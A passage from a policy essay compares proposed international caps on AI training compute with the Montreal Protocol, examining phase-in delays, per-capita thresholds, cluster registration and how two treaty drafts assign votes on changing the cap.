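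Industrial countries ended nearly all production and use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the substances it originally set out to control. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific assessment expected the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. It is hard to say how much of this success the delay and the fund explain, because the protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with non-parties, which gave China and India reasons to join apart from the money. Since the protocol combined denial of access with compensation, it is a better precedent for a cap that includes both than for one that includes neither.

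A ten-year delay would be much more dangerous for AI training than for ozone-depleting chemicals. Ozone damage depends on the total quantity released, so a country with low consumption could continue for a while without doing much harm. Supporters of a compute cap fear that a single training run could be catastrophic, wherever it took place. Foreign developers could also move their work to a country with a delay, and the finished model would be easy to copy abroad, so a limit to domestic needs would be almost meaningless. If efficiency gains also cut the compute needed for a capability threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^21 in ten years, and sixteen H100s could train it in three days.

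Other differences also count against the comparison:

- **Substitutes:** refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. A developer under a cap has no known substitute for a large training run that produces an equally capable general model.
- **Detection:** CFCs leave traces in the air. When emissions of one of them rose after 2012, scientists used monitoring stations in East Asia to trace much of the increase to eastern China. A training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.
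- **Costs:** an accountant can estimate what it costs to convert a factory. Nobody knows what Brazil would lose by giving up a model it might have trained in 2032.

A per-person threshold would also let China claim the ten-year delay, which the United States would probably reject. Assuming a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, of which the United States has 72% and China 10%, the United States has about 42 for every 1,000 people and China about 1.4. The Montreal Protocol's threshold was roughly a quarter of American consumption per person. A compute threshold set at the same fraction would be about 10 per 1,000, far above China's level. The Montreal Protocol treated China as a developing country, but a compute treaty could hardly exempt the second-largest AI power for ten years.

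Delay makes more sense for registers and inspections than for the cap. The MIRI draft gives every state 120 days to find all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and bring them into declared facilities, which would be difficult for a country with no agency for the task. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative in which states would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. The duties would then reach the United States and China first. But they note that states would also have more time to hide chips. A treaty could reduce that risk by tracking all new sales from the start and giving small countries extra time only for chips they already had.

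Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, would widen this approach by giving states different duties according to their capacity and creating a fund for AI training and infrastructure, modelled on the Green Climate Fund. A compute threshold already sorts states by capacity to some extent, so their tiers would add most where a low limit brings small clusters under the treaty. The Green Climate Fund is a less convincing model because it depends on voluntary pledges, and in 2025 the United States cancelled $4 billion that it had promised but not paid. Ullah and Sohail observe that American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement made other countries more sceptical of international commitments. A follower would be safer with a fund whose members owe agreed shares of a budget, as in the Multilateral Fund, especially if its own duty to keep registers depended on payment.

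Even then, a state without large clusters would have little leverage. It could refuse to register its few hundred chips, but the leading states might care less about this than they once cared about CFCs in Indian refrigerators. A state that hosts a large data centre is in a stronger position, because it could close the centre or stop admitting inspectors. Small states would have to bargain as a group before joining, while the leaders still wanted their signatures.

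### A say in moving the line

A follower state that accepts a compute cap today also accepts any later changes to it. As training needs less compute, the cap may have to be lowered towards the amounts that the state's universities and hospitals use, so the state has good reason to ask who can change it.

The two drafts start the same way. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the threshold immediately. The change lasts 30 days and then lapses unless the Executive Council approves it. The drafts differ in how that council decides:

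| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| First members of the council | United States and China | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Keeping a new threshold after 30 days | Both must agree | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority vote after 24 hours |
| Allowing larger runs for purposes such as medicine | The technical body decides, but either council member can veto | Two-thirds of the council |
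| Other states | May attend and debate if the council selects them | Elect the ten members, who serve two-year terms |

The second design could shift considerable power to the ten elected states. If all 15 members attend, eight votes make a majority, so the elected states could change the threshold even if all five permanent members objected. If only ten attend, the minimum for a meeting, six votes would be enough. Together, the ten elected states could also approve larger training runs, provided the agency's head considered them safe.

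An individual follower would gain much less than the group. If 188 states shared ten elected seats equally, each would serve two years in every 38. The general conference elects those ten members but does not approve changes to the threshold. Any party can block an amendment to the main articles by voting against it, but changing the threshold does not count as an amendment. Kenya, for example, could block a change to the voting procedure but could not stop the council from lowering the cap.

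Under the other draft, Kenya would have no vote on the threshold. Scher and colleagues say that the council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. That description fits the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, better than a state that depends on imported chips. They favour powerful states because a small council is more flexible and because these states will join only if membership serves their security and economic interests.

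The argument about powerful countries is stronger than the one about flexibility. The United States would probably not stop a training run worth billions of dollars because six states with no such run had voted to lower the cap. It could leave the agreement, and few other countries could make it comply. But speed does not require a council of two, since the larger council would vote after a day. A small council can also be slow to act. If China or the United States vetoed a lower cap for two years while better methods made training three times as productive each year, a run at the limit could achieve what had previously taken nine times as much compute.

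Wider voting could weaken the restriction or tighten it. Follower states might vote for a higher threshold to keep the option of building a large model, or approve too many exceptions for medicine and industry. They might equally vote for a lower threshold, because most of the immediate cost would fall on American and Chinese companies. Leading states have reason to fear both outcomes, since a restriction that is too loose may fail and one that is too strict may push them to leave the agreement.

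The Montreal Protocol's voting rule offers a compromise. Its members try to agree on changes to the limits, but as a last resort they can adopt them by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. If a compute treaty put the United States and China in one group and everyone else in the other, each of the two would keep its veto, because a majority of their group would require both. Followers would gain a collective veto. But either group could then block a necessary reduction, which is the leaders' most reasonable objection to wider voting.

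A treaty could limit that risk by giving followers the second vote only on changes that affect them directly. The United States and China could tighten a 10^26 FLOP threshold on their own, but changing the 16-chip limit would also require the consent of the states whose universities and hospitals it would affect.
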